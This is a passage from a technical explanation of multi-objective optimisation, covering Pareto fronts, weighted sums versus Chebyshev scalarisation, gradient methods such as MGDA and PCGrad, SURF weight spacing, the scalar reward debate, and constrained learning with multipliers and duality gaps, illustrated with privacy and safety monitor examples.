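For more values, Chen, Hwang and Tsai (2009), in *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples*, use a recursion. Write *M*(*d*) for the expected number of undominated designs on *d* values, and *H*ₖ for the sum 1 + 1/2^*k* + 1/3^*k* + … + 1/*n*^*k*, where *n* is the number of designs. Then *M*(1) = 1 and

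*M*(*d*) = [*H*₁ × *M*(*d*−1) + *H*₂ × *M*(*d*−2) + … + *H*₍d−1₎ × *M*(1)] / (*d* − 1).

With 1,000 designs, *H*₁ is 7.49 and *H*₂ is 1.64, so *M*(3) = (7.49 × 7.49 + 1.64 × 1) / 2, or about 29. Continuing in the same way gives the other figures.

| Number of values | Undominated designs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 6 | 270 |
| 10 | 765 |

As the number of designs *n* grows and the number of values *d* stays fixed, the count of undominated designs approaches (ln *n*)^(*d*−1) / (*d*−1)!, a formula that Ilienko and Jin (2026) quote from earlier work in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*. The formula is inaccurate for 1,000 designs. With five values, it gives 95, while the recursion gives 157. Ilienko and Jin's own result is that dominance stops eliminating designs at about 2.885 × ln *n* values. For 1,000 designs, that is 20 values, and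 only about one design is then dominated.

This weakens NSGA-II's main way of telling good designs from bad. According to *Optimal Distribution of Solutions for Crowding Distance on Linear Pareto Fronts*, after the early generations the first group alone usually has more members than the next population can hold. Selection then depends almost entirely on crowding distance.

Real scores are seldom independent, and correlation between them can greatly change the number of undominated designs. One design dominates the rest if all the values rank the designs in the same order, but every design is undominated if two values rank them in exactly opposite orders. *Aggregate Skyline Join Queries* (2012) describes both extremes for database records, where a "skyline" is the set of undominated records.

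Chen, Hwang and Tsai also studied random designs whose scores cannot add up to more than a fixed total, so a high score on one value leaves less for the others. Their formula gives about 55 undominated designs out of 1,000 with two values, compared with 7.5 when the scores are independent. With six values, it gives 863, compared with 270.

In *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues, 2012), each design is a string of 18 yes-or-no settings, so there are 262,144 possible designs. Changing the correlation between the values changed the number of Pareto-optimal designs by several orders of magnitude. There is a limit to how strongly several values can conflict. If every pair of *d* values has the same correlation, that correlation can't be lower than −1/(*d*−1), which is −0.5 for three values and −0.25 for five.

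Correlation between the values also affects how easily a search gets stuck. A search that moves only to neighbouring designs that dominate the current one can stop at any design that no neighbour dominates. *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (2012) counted such designs in the same kind of problem with two values, and found 672 when the correlation was 0.9 and 82,093 when it was −0.9.

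Positive correlation does less to reduce the number of undominated options when there are many values. In a test with 50,000 records and 20 attributes, *Preference Elicitation in Prioritized Skyline Queries* (2010) found 41,716 undominated records when the attributes were negatively correlated, 37,019 when they were independent and 33,888 when they were positively correlated.

Nobody can sensibly choose from a list that long, but setting a minimum score for each value can shorten it. If 1,000 designs have five independent scores, about 1,000 / 2⁵ = 31 of them will be in the better half on every value. About 20 of those 31 are undominated, compared with 157 of the original 1,000.

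### Exact search

An algorithm can compute the whole front exactly if there are few enough situations and the engineer knows what each action leads to. In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir do this for a simulated fire. Each design is a protocol, a policy that sets how strongly a firefighter should favour each action in each situation, from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (obligatory).

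Each situation combines one of five levels of fire, zero to four people inside, equipment that is ready or not, good or poor visibility, and one of four levels of the firefighter's health, giving 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 400 situations. The two values are professionalism, which means following the fire service's rules and principles, and proximity, which means understanding the community and how the fire affects it. Each of the five actions has a score for both values.

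| Action | Effect | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | Gets one person out | Lower in a worse fire or poor visibility | 1 |
| Contain the fire | Lowers the fire by one level | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Suppress it aggressively | Lowers the fire by two levels | 0.6, or 0.3 if equipment isn't ready | 0.5 |
| Coordinate with other agencies | Makes the equipment ready | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Assess and plan | Makes visibility good | 1 | −0.5 |

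Pointless actions, such as evacuating an empty building, score −1 on both values. So does any action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated. The researchers chose these numbers to illustrate the method.

One protocol is to assess first, then contain the fire completely, then evacuate. In the paper's worked example this takes one step of assessing, three of containing and four of evacuating, and each evacuation scores 0.9 on professionalism because the fire is out. With a discount factor of 0.7, the totals are

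professionalism: 1 + 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³) + 0.9 × (0.7⁴ + 0.7⁵ + 0.7⁶ + 0.7⁷) = 2.77

proximity: −0.5 + 0.2 × (0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³) + 1 × (0.7⁴ + 0.7⁵ + 0.7⁶ + 0.7⁷) = 0.41

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues multiply both by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which keeps scores between −1 and 1. The protocol therefore scores 0.83 on professionalism and 0.12 on proximity. Proximity is low because the four rescues come last. They would be worth 4 points without discounting, but they add only 0.61 to the total.

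The researchers used Pareto value iteration to find the best protocols. It extends value iteration, a standard method for optimizing a single score. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each situation, the best return available from there. It updates this number by adding each action's reward to the discounted number stored for the next situation and keeping the highest result. It repeats this for all situations until the numbers stop changing.

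With two values there may be no single best return, so Pareto value iteration stores a set of undominated returns for each situation. Suppose containing the fire leads to a situation with two stored returns, (1,0.5) and (0.4,1), written as (professionalism, proximity). Containing scores (0.8,0.2), so it offers

(0.8,0.2) + 0.7 × (1,0.5) = (1.5,0.55) and (0.8,0.2) + 0.7 × (0.4,1) = (1.08,0.9).

Suppose that coordinating scores (0.5, −0.1) and leads to a situation where only (1, 0.5) is stored. Coordinating then yields (1.2, 0.25). The algorithm pools the three results and deletes (1.2, 0.25) because (1.5, 0.55) dominates it, scoring higher on both values.

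In the fire example, the sets stopped changing after four iterations, and the set for the starting situation contained 50 Pareto-optimal protocols. The one with the highest proximity scored 0.48 on professionalism and 0.74 on proximity. It scored 0.35 lower on professionalism than "assess, contain, evacuate" but 0.62 higher on proximity, so neither protocol dominates the other.

The algorithm returns scores without the protocols that achieve them, so someone who picks a score must then work out the protocol. At the starting situation, the researchers looked for an action whose reward, plus 0.7 times one of the returns stored for the next situation, equals the chosen score. For the protocol with the most proximity, evacuating matched exactly and the closest alternative, aggressive suppression, missed by 0.21, so the protocol starts with evacuating. Repeating this step from each new situation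 recovers the remaining actions.

The result is exact only for the supplied model and scores, and the amount of computation grows quickly in larger problems. In the fire example, each action has only one possible outcome. If an action could lead to either of two situations with 50 stored returns each, the algorithm would have to evaluate 50 × 50 = 2,500 combinations for that action alone.

Evolutionary search can handle much larger problems, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the front, as Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Divide and Learn*. They seek a compromise between scale and guarantees for problems such as chip design, where scoring one design can take hours of simulation. Their algorithm splits a design into overlapping groups of choices and learns which option tends to work in each position. On standard benchmarks, it reached 80–98% of the performance of solvers built for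 the specific problem. They also prove a bound on how far its choices fall short of the best design over time. The bound applies to one combined score at a time, so mapping a front takes a separate run for each way of combining the values.

### Gradient search

A neural network can have billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) say in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* that evolutionary algorithms work poorly at this size because the space of possible parameter values is too large to explore by trial and error. Training uses gradients instead. The gradient of a score lists how fast the score rises as each parameter increases. Changing the parameters in proportion to these rates raises the score the most for a small step of a given size.

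With two values there are two gradients, which may conflict. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (2,0) for privacy and (−1,1) for safety. Multiplying a step by a score's gradient entry by entry and adding the results gives the rate at which the step changes that score. A step along the privacy gradient changes safety at a rate of 2 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −2, so following that gradient alone makes the model less safe. A step along the average of the two gradients, (0.5,0.5), raises privacy at a rate of 1 and changes safety at a rate of 0.

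Multiple-gradient descent looks for a direction that makes the smallest improvement as large as possible. (The name assumes scores to be minimised, such as errors, but the method works the same way upwards.) The answer turns out to be the shortest arrow that a weighted average of the gradients can produce. With weight *w* on privacy, the average is (3*w* − 1, 1 − *w*). Its squared length is (3*w* − 1)² + (1 − *w*)², which is smallest at *w* = 0.4. The direction is therefore

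0.4 × (2,0) + 0.6 × (−1,1) = (0.2,0.6),

which raises both scores at a rate of 0.4. The algorithm takes a small step this way, computes the new gradients and solves for new weights. Unlike the weights in a weighted sum, these say nothing about how much anyone cares about privacy or safety.

Another method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the example, the privacy gradient becomes (1,1) and the safety gradient becomes (0,1), which add up to (1,2). This direction also improves both scores, but it raises privacy twice as fast as safety. CAGrad considers only directions within a set distance of the plain average and picks the one that makes the smallest improvement as large as possible.

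Multiple-gradient descent stops when some weighted average of the gradients is zero, because no small step then improves every score at once. Such a design is called Pareto-stationary. Every Pareto-optimal design in the interior of the search space is Pareto-stationary, but the reverse holds only under extra conditions, such as convexity, which neural networks don't meet.

For example, suppose one number *x* describes a monitor. For *x* between 0 and 3, it scores 4 − (*x* − 1)² for privacy and 4 − (*x* − 2)² for safety. At *x* = 1.5, both scores are 3.75. Increasing *x* raises safety and lowers privacy at the same rate, and decreasing it does the opposite, so the search stops. If a monitor at *x* = 8 scores 6 on both, it is better than the one the search found, but no sequence of small improvements leads there. The search can also stop too early when only one score is at a flat spot, because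 putting all the weight on that score makes the weighted average of the slopes zero, even though the other score could still rise.

For neural networks, proving that the method converges normally means proving that it reaches a Pareto-stationary design. Training also usually estimates gradients from small batches of data, and the resulting noise can make the weights unstable.

The method also takes more computation and memory because each step needs a separate gradient for every value, and each gradient requires its own backward pass through the network. One shortcut computes gradients only for the output of the last layer that the values share, which has far fewer numbers than the full set of parameters. Another updates the weights only every few steps, which saves time but can noticeably lower performance.

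A single run finds one design, and the user can't choose where on the front it lies. Chen and colleagues describe several ways to find more designs. Pareto Multi-Task Learning divides the space of scores into sectors and runs a search in each one. Other methods train a set of models together to increase their joint hypervolume, or train one model that takes the user's preferences as an input. A simpler option is to train on a weighted sum of the scores and repeat with different weights. This needs only one backward pass per step but can miss parts of the front.

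## When does a weighted sum miss good designs?

B is the only Pareto-optimal monitor that scores at least 3 on both values, yet a weighted sum never selects it. To see why, let *w* be the weight on privacy and 1 − *w* the weight on safety. The totals are

A: 9*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + 8*w*

B: 4*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4

C: *w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 8*w*

B matches or beats A only if *w* is at most 3/8, and matches or beats C only if *w* is at least 5/8. No weight meets both conditions. B comes closest to the top score at *w* = 1/2, where it totals 4 and A and C each total 5.

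### The supporting line

The same thing can happen with any set of designs. On a plot with privacy on one axis and safety on the other, designs with equal weighted totals lie on a straight line whose slope is set by the weights. Maximising the total means sliding this line outwards for as long as it still touches a design. A design can therefore have the highest total only if some such line passes through it with every other design on or below the line. This is called a supporting line, or a supporting hyperplane when there are more than two values.

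B has no supporting line, because the line through A and C, where the two scores add up to 10, passes above it. The camera that scores (6,6) lies above that line and has the highest weighted sum for any privacy weight between 3/8 and 5/8. A new design scoring (4.5,4.5) would dominate B, but no weights would give it the highest sum either.

On some fronts, a weighted sum misses nearly every design. Suppose monitors come in a continuous range for which √privacy + √safety = 3, so that the front runs from (9,0) through (4,1), (2.25,2.25) and (1,4) to (0,9). Researchers call this front concave because it curves inwards, towards the origin. As Chen and colleagues note, weighted sums find only the endpoints of a concave front. With weights of 0.5 each, the balanced monitor totals 2.25 and each endpoint totals 4.5. An engineer who tried a hundred different weights would get only the two endpoint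 monitors, and might wrongly conclude that no compromise exists. Methods that enforce limits by automatically adjusting weights, called multipliers, have the same problem.

### Measuring from an ideal point

The Chebyshev rule (many papers spell it Tchebycheff) avoids the problem by not adding scores together. It starts from an ideal point made of the best available score on each value, which is (9,9) for the monitors. It then finds how far each design falls short of that point on each value, multiplies each shortfall by that value's weight, and picks the design whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest.

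A falls short of the ideal score by 0 on privacy and 8 on safety, B by 5 on both, and C by 8 on privacy and 0 on safety. With weights of one half, the largest weighted shortfalls are 4, 2.5 and 4, so the rule picks B. It still picks B for any privacy weight between 5/13 and 8/13. When the weights are equal and both values have the same ideal score, as here, the rule makes the same choice as "best worst score". Changing the weights lets the rule reach the rest of the front.

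A theorem from 1983 shows that a design is optimal under the Chebyshev rule for some choice of weights if and only if it is weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other design is better on every value. A new monitor scoring (4,3), for example, is weakly Pareto-optimal even though B dominates it, because B isn't better on privacy. With a privacy weight of 0.6, both have a largest weighted shortfall of 3, so the rule might return either one. If only one design minimizes the largest weighted shortfall, that design is always Pareto-optimal.

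The rule can also take a lot of computation to optimise. While privacy has the larger weighted shortfall, the rule's gradient depends only on privacy. One step towards better privacy can make safety the larger shortfall, and the next step then depends only on safety. The rule isn't smooth, because its slope jumps where the two shortfalls are equal, and the best design often lies exactly there. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows a search zigzagging towards its target for this reason. For convex problems, the number of steps needed to get within an error ε grows like 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for a smooth score. Making the answer ten times as accurate can therefore take a hundred times as many steps instead of ten.

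Their remedy is to replace the largest weighted shortfall with a smooth approximation. If the weighted shortfalls are *a*₁ and *a*₂, the smoothed score is

μ × ln(e^(*a*₁/μ) + e^(*a*₂/μ)),

where μ sets the amount of smoothing. For *m* values, this is never below the largest weighted shortfall and never more than μ × ln *m* above it. With two values and μ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. The table uses equal weights, and lower scores are better.

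| Design | Weighted shortfalls | Largest | Smoothed, μ = 1 | Smoothed, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 4 | 4.00 | 4.02 | 9.13 |
| B | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.50 | 3.19 | 9.43 |
| C | 4 and 0 | 4.00 | 4.02 | 9.13 |
| D | 3 and 3 | 3.00 | 3.69 | 9.93 |

B ranks first with μ = 1 but below A and C with μ = 10. Heavy smoothing makes the rule close to a weighted sum again, so an engineer who wants the designs that a weighted sum misses has to keep μ small, even though this slows training.

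Like a weighted sum, the smoothed rule needs only one backward pass per step. It also breaks the tie between B and the monitor scoring (4,3), because the smaller shortfall now counts a little. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) applies the smoothed rule to reinforcement learning and reports that, under certain conditions, it can find every Pareto-optimal policy while excluding policies that are only weakly optimal.

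### Mixing designs at random

There is a good argument that a weighted sum doesn't miss anything worth having. Suppose the care service tosses a fair coin for each resident to choose between monitor A and monitor C. Average privacy and average safety are then both (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The mix beats B on both averages, so B isn't Pareto-optimal if the service can mix monitors and cares only about averages. Changing the odds of the coin gives every point on the straight line between A and C, and mixing fills in any inward curve the same way.

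Policies choose actions with given probabilities, so they can mix options, but a weighted sum still can't single out the fifty-fifty mix of A and C. With equal weights, A, C and every mix of the two have the same total of 5, and with any other weights either A or C alone scores highest.

A KL penalty, the charge for moving away from a reference model, removes the tie. Suppose that a policy installs A with probability *p* and C otherwise, that the reference policy uses a fair coin, and that β = 1. The fair coin costs nothing, while always installing the same monitor costs 0.69. The penalty therefore bends the front outwards in the middle, and each weight has exactly one best policy:

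*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(16*w* − 8)).

*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) gives general conditions under which this works. Under these conditions, every choice of weights leads to a single Pareto-optimal policy, and every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some weights. The main condition is that the designs have a second description in which every score is strongly convex, or bowl-shaped, when the aim is to minimise it. For a policy, this description is the discounted share of time it spends taking each action in each situation. Averaging two such descriptions gives a description of another policy, and the KL penalty adds the curvature needed for strong convexity.

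The proof also requires each situation to occur with at least some minimum frequency, because otherwise the second description doesn't determine the policy. The result applies to the best policy for each weight, which training a neural network may not find. The front is made up of penalised scores, so it changes with β and the reference model, and a strong penalty can rule out policies that somebody would want.

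The coin toss also has a moral drawback. Half the residents get a help button with a safety score of 1, and the other half live with cameras in every room and a privacy score of 1. Nobody gets a monitor that scores 5 on either value. A resident who wants a reasonable amount of both safety and privacy would be better off with B, even though the mix has higher averages. Likewise, a language model that refuses half of a set of borderline requests and answers the rest carelessly could have the same average scores as one that answers all of them cautiously. A developer who looked only at the averages would miss the difference, but users would notice it.

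### Evenly spaced weights

A developer who wants to offer a range of trade-offs usually trains one model for each of several evenly spaced weights. The resulting models are rarely evenly spread across the trade-offs, and Jiang and colleagues explain why. The coin-toss policy is a small example. The averages below leave out the penalty.

| Privacy weight | Probability of A | Average privacy | Average safety |
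|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.018 | 1.14 | 8.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.982 | 8.86 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.9997 | 9.00 | 1.00 |

Four of the five policies are almost pure A or pure C. The largest gap between neighbouring policies is about 27 times the smallest. The developer would need weights of 0, 0.43, 0.5, 0.57 and 1 to get average privacy scores of roughly 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

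Jiang and colleagues compare the weight to a dial that moves a point along the front at an uneven speed. If the developer knows the speed at each setting, adding it up gives the distance travelled, and the right weights are those that divide the total distance into equal parts. The speed is usually unknown before training, so SURF (Sampling Uniformly along the Pareto Front) estimates it in rounds:

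1. Train briefly at evenly spaced weights.
2. Measure the distances between the scores of neighbouring policies and add them up along the front.
3. Fit a curve that relates weight to distance, and blend it with the previous estimate to keep the process stable.
4. Read off new weights at equal distances, and continue training each policy from where it stopped.

The researchers prove that with *N* gaps between policies, the error in the estimated curve shrinks to a floor proportional to 1/*N*². The proof covers two values and requires them to conflict everywhere along the front, because otherwise changing the weight would not change the policy.

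They tested SURF on three simulated tasks and one language model, giving it the same amount of training as the evenly weighted runs. The gap ratio in the table is the largest distance between neighbours divided by the smallest, so a ratio of 1 means perfectly even spacing.

| Task | Values in conflict | Gap ratio, even weights | Gap ratio, SURF | Change in hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Treasure and time | 17.16 | 1.45 | +111% |
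| Fishwood | Fish and wood | 1.75 | 1.12 | almost none |
| Mountain car | Speed and effort | 74.96 | 3.75 | +25% |
| Reddit summaries | Quality and factual accuracy | 5.89 | 2.93 | +7% |

The Fishwood result and another from Deep Sea Treasure show that even spacing and a good front are separate things. In Deep Sea Treasure, a method that averages the parameters of trained models had a gap ratio of 1.04, better than SURF's, but produced policies that lay off the front.

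The language-model result is the least certain. The model had only half a billion parameters and was scored on ten batches of 64 prompts. SURF's gap ratio varied across those batches with a standard deviation of 5.35, which is larger than its average. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30, which makes the improvement in spacing more believable.

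### How often the gap matters

None of this shows that inward-curving (concave) fronts are common. In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that such fronts "may arise" when developers train language models for several values, and that weighted sums would then miss the compromises. They support this with a geometrical argument but don't measure how often it happens.

Their argument and SURF's are mostly about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues study the average scores of policies, which can mix. Gu and colleagues' method selects individual answers from a fixed dataset to train on, and an answer is like a single monitor. A dataset can contain a balanced answer that no weighted sum would pick, even if the front of policies is convex. Weighted sums also can't distinguish answers with equal totals, such as (9,1) and (1,9) under equal weights,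 and training on both may teach the model conflicting habits.

ParetoHqD instead represents a preference as a direction, given by a ray from the ideal point through a compromise point, and trains on high-scoring answers close to that ray. For the monitors, with scores from 1 to 9 and equal preferences, the ray runs from (9,9) through (5,5), and B lies on it. Gu and colleagues report better results than five other methods on two alignment tasks. But ParetoHqD also changes how much data the model trains on and adds a second round of training, so its better results aren't evidence that the fronts were concave.

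In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a city where an agent allocates resources such as water and labour to competing needs. They made the fronts deliberately difficult by choosing scoring formulas that make them curve inwards or break into pieces. They test each policy without randomness, so mixing can't fill the gaps. Of the rules they tried, smoothed Chebyshev was the most robust when fronts were highly non-convex.

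Even when the rule can in principle select a design, the agent may not find it, and it was still a long way from solving the hardest problems. On the simplest problem, which has a smooth convex front, the agent covered all of the ideal hypervolume. On two of the hardest, the best results from any of four methods were 0.282 and 0.295 of the ideal. Those problems also have sparse rewards, with no credit for meeting a need until production passes a threshold, so the shape of the front is only part of the explanation. The rule also needs an ideal point, which the agent doesn't know in advance. The researchers used the best scores seen so far, so the target moves during training.

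In some tasks the values hardly conflict. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) searched for better agent harnesses, the prompts, tools and control software around a language model. A language model repeatedly rewrote the harness to produce code that passed its tests and resisted a known attack. In one run on 30 tasks, the early front had two members, one scoring 70.0% on function and 70.0% on security and the other 56.7% and 76.7%. A weighted sum can find both members of a two-member front. By the third round, a single harness scored 70.0% and 76.7% and was best on both. The conflict returned on a separate set of tasks, where two harnesses from the same run remained undominated.

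Even so, the Chebyshev rule did better than a weighted sum in the same project. With the other parts of the system held fixed, harnesses chosen by the Chebyshev rule produced code that was both working and secure on 76.7% of tasks, against 70.0% for the weighted sum. For security alone, the figures were 93.3% and 73.3%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the search. Under a weighted sum, a larger gain on one value makes up for a loss on the other, while the Chebyshev rule directs the search toward whichever value has the largest weighted shortfall. The lead in working and secure code is two tasks out of 30, averaged over three runs, and the search used these same tasks, so it is suggestive at best.

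Some evidence favours simple weights. Lin and colleagues cite several studies of networks trained on many tasks at once, in which methods that adjust the direction of each training step couldn't clearly beat a well-tuned weighted sum, or even one with random weights. A weighted sum is a sensible first attempt for a developer who needs one good model, but it is a much riskier way to find out which compromises exist.

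### Can one reward express several values?

The limits of weighted sums are part of a larger dispute about reinforcement learning. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) proposed that maximising reward could account for all the abilities associated with intelligence. They defined reward as a single number at each step and said it could represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that weighted combinations can't reach the concave parts of a front, and that some preferences, such as giving one objective strict priority over another, can't be expressed as a single number.

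Silver and colleagues are right in the sense that a service that already knows it wants B can give a reward of 1 for B and 0 for everything else. The Chebyshev rule also produces a single number. Ethical embedding shows that even strict priority has an equivalent set of weights for a fixed, finite set of options. But the service has to know the options before it can choose such a reward, and it has to choose again when they change.

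Vamplew and colleagues point out in their 2024 overview that a non-linear utility function has to apply to the accumulated returns, not to each step's reward. Suppose the service judges a policy by the lower of its two scores. One policy earns (1,0) and then (0,1), and another earns (0.4,0.4) twice. Taking the lower score at each step and adding gives 0 for the first policy and 0.8 for the second. Adding each score across the steps first and then taking the lower total gives 1 and 0.8, so the first policy ranks higher.

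The service faces the same choice across residents. If it averages each score over all homes and then takes the lower average, the coin toss between A and C has averages of (5,5), so it gets 5 and beats B's 4. If it takes the lower score in each home and then averages, the coin toss gets 1 and B wins with 4. Researchers call the first approach scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns.

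A single reward can express the home-by-home version. At the end of each case, the service gives the lower of the two totals as the reward, although the learner then has to keep track of the totals so far. No single reward of this kind can express the version based on averages if the service prefers the coin toss between A and C to either monitor alone. Whatever rewards the service attaches to A and C, the coin toss earns an average of the two, so it can never be strictly better than both.

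Whether it makes sense to add up a value across homes depends on the value. Total energy use is a sum, so low use in one home can offset high use in another. Safety is harder to treat this way, because cameras in one home don't help a resident who falls in another.

Vamplew and colleagues also make a more practical argument. A learner that receives only a combined reward has no separate record of privacy and safety, so it has to start learning again from new rewards if the service changes its priorities. A learner that keeps the scores separate can prepare policies for several priorities and switch between them almost at once. The case for separate scores is therefore strongest when people expect their priorities to change. Vamplew and colleagues add that animals seem to work this way, with separate systems for pain, which needs an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait for hours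 or days. That is evidence about how animals evolved, and it doesn't rule out a single reward producing similar behaviour.

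## How does a system learn while holding to several limits?

A service choosing among four monitors can quickly check which ones have a safety score of at least 3 and pick the most private of those. Training a neural network under a similar limit is harder because nobody can list which settings of its billions of parameters meet the limit. The usual solution is to turn each limit into a weighted score and let the algorithm adjust the weight until the limit holds.

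### The multiplier method

Suppose a design is a single number *x*, its score is 10*x* − *x*², and *x* may be at most 3. Without the limit, the best choice is *x* = 5, which scores 25. The multiplier method drops the limit and charges λ for each unit of *x* above 3, so the learner maximises

10*x* − *x*² − λ(*x* − 3).

The charge λ is the multiplier. For a given λ, the slope 10 − 2*x* − λ is zero at *x* = 5 − λ/2, so that is the learner's best choice. The algorithm then updates the multiplier:

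new λ = λ + step × (*x* − 3), or 0 if this is negative.

The multiplier rises while *x* is above the limit and falls when there is slack. Starting from λ = 0 with a step of 1, the first rounds are:

| Round | Multiplier | *x* | Amount over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 0.25 |

Each round halves the remaining distance, so *x* approaches 3 and the multiplier approaches 4.

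The final multiplier, 4, is the rate at which the score rises as the limit is relaxed. Relaxing the limit from *x* = 3 to 3.1 raises the score from 21 to 21.39, a gain of 0.39, close to 4 × 0.1. If the limit were 6, the learner would stay at *x* = 5 and the multiplier would stay at 0, because relaxing that limit would not raise the score.

The step size matters. With a step of 4, the multiplier alternates between 0 and 8, and *x* alternates between 5 and 1. The average of *x* is 3, the right answer, but *x* never equals 3 in any round.

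With several limits, each has its own multiplier. If *f* is the objective and the limits are *g*₁(*x*) ≤ *c*₁ up to *g*ₘ(*x*) ≤ *c*ₘ, the learner maximises

*f*(*x*) − λ₁(*g*₁(*x*) − *c*₁) − … − λₘ(*g*ₘ(*x*) − *c*ₘ),

and each multiplier moves in proportion to the amount by which *x* breaks its own limit. Suppose the example has a second limit, *x* ≤ 4.

| Round | Multiplier for *x* ≤ 3 | Multiplier for *x* ≤ 4 | *x* |
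|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.25 |

The looser limit's multiplier briefly rises above zero, then returns to zero once *x* is below 4. The engineer doesn't need to know in advance which limits will matter. If two limits contradict each other, such as *x* ≤ 3 and *x* ≥ 4, both multipliers grow forever. A later section covers that case.

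### The duality gap

The method works well here because each multiplier has one best *x*, which moves smoothly as the multiplier changes. The four monitors behave differently. To get the most privacy with a safety score of at least 3, the service would maximise privacy + λ × (safety − 3), which gives

A: 9 − 2λ

B: 4 + λ

C: 1 + 6λ

D: 3

A feasible monitor's total is never below its privacy score, because its safety score is at least 3. For any λ, the highest total among the monitors is therefore an upper bound on any feasible monitor's privacy score. The lowest such bound is 7, at λ = 1, where A and C tie. The best feasible monitor is B, with a privacy score of 4. The difference between the lowest bound and B's score is the duality gap, which is 3.

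With a step of 0.2, the multiplier λ goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, then back to 0. The algorithm picks A three times, then C once, and repeats this cycle forever. It never picks B, for the same reason that a weighted sum never does. Over one cycle, average privacy is (9 + 9 + 9 + 1)/4 = 7 and average safety is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3. A service that used A in three homes out of four and C in the fourth would meet the limit on average and close the gap. But a service that stopped the algorithm at a random round and installed that round's monitor in every home would have a three in four chance of choosing A, which has a safety score of 1.

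Adding designs can also close the gap. The monitor scoring (7,3), which evolutionary search produced earlier, lies on the line between A and C. It meets the limit by itself, and its privacy score of 7 equals the bound.

### What a learner must guarantee

A learner also sees only a sample of cases, so a model that meets a limit on the training data may break it on new data. In ordinary learning theory, a model is "probably approximately correct" if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its average error on new data is within ε of the best available. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) adds a second requirement, that the model violates each limit by at most ε. This must hold on average for some limits and in nearly every individual case for others.

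One theorem shows that learning under limits is no harder than learning without them, provided the class of models is learnable in the ordinary sense and the losses are bounded. Under these conditions, it is enough to impose the limits on the training sample. The number of examples needed grows like (*d* + ln(1/δ))/ε², where *d* measures how complex the class is, ε is the error allowed, and δ is the allowed probability of exceeding that error. Halving ε therefore takes four times as much data, with or without limits.

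*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) later gave a counterexample showing that this claim is too strong. It has two candidate models with true losses of 1/16 and 1/8. Both meet both true limits, but with no slack on at least one. In any sample, random error tightens one limit or the other just enough to exclude the better model. The learner therefore picks the worse model however much data it has. The later theorems avoid this by assuming Slater's condition, which requires at least one design that meets every limit with room to spare.

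Chamon and colleagues then analyse the multiplier method itself. They prove that, with high probability, the bound it computes from the sample differs from the true best feasible loss by at most

(1 + Δ)(*M*ν + ζ).

- ζ is the sampling error, which typically shrinks like one over the square root of the number of examples.
- ν measures how closely a single model in the class can imitate a blend of several.
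- *M* is the most that a loss can change per unit change in the model's output.
- Δ is the largest total of the multipliers, and so reflects how expensive the limits are.

For example, if *M* = 1, ν = 0.01, ζ = 0.02 and Δ = 4, the error is at most 5 × 0.03 = 0.15. Δ can't exceed the largest possible loss divided by the slack in Slater's condition. With losses between 0 and 1, a slack of 0.25 keeps Δ at 4 or below. Strict limits make the guarantee much weaker, since a slack of 0.05 allows a Δ of 20, which raises the error bound to 0.63.

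### Why rich model classes make the gap small

A rich class of models helps by making ν smaller. Suppose the care service writes a rule that chooses a monitor from a home's exact location. With suitable boundaries, the rule can assign A to three quarters of homes and C to the rest. This single rule uses no randomness but has the same averages as the mix, so it closes the duality gap. A class of models that can divide the inputs in any way like this has no gap under Slater's condition, even if its losses aren't convex. Neural networks can't copy every such division exactly, but a large network can come close, which makes ν small.

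The proof for non-convex losses covers classification and requires that no single input have a positive probability within any class. Otherwise, the inputs might not divide in the right proportions. These conditions are unnecessary if all the losses are convex in the model's output. A larger network usually needs more data, so ζ tends to rise as ν falls.

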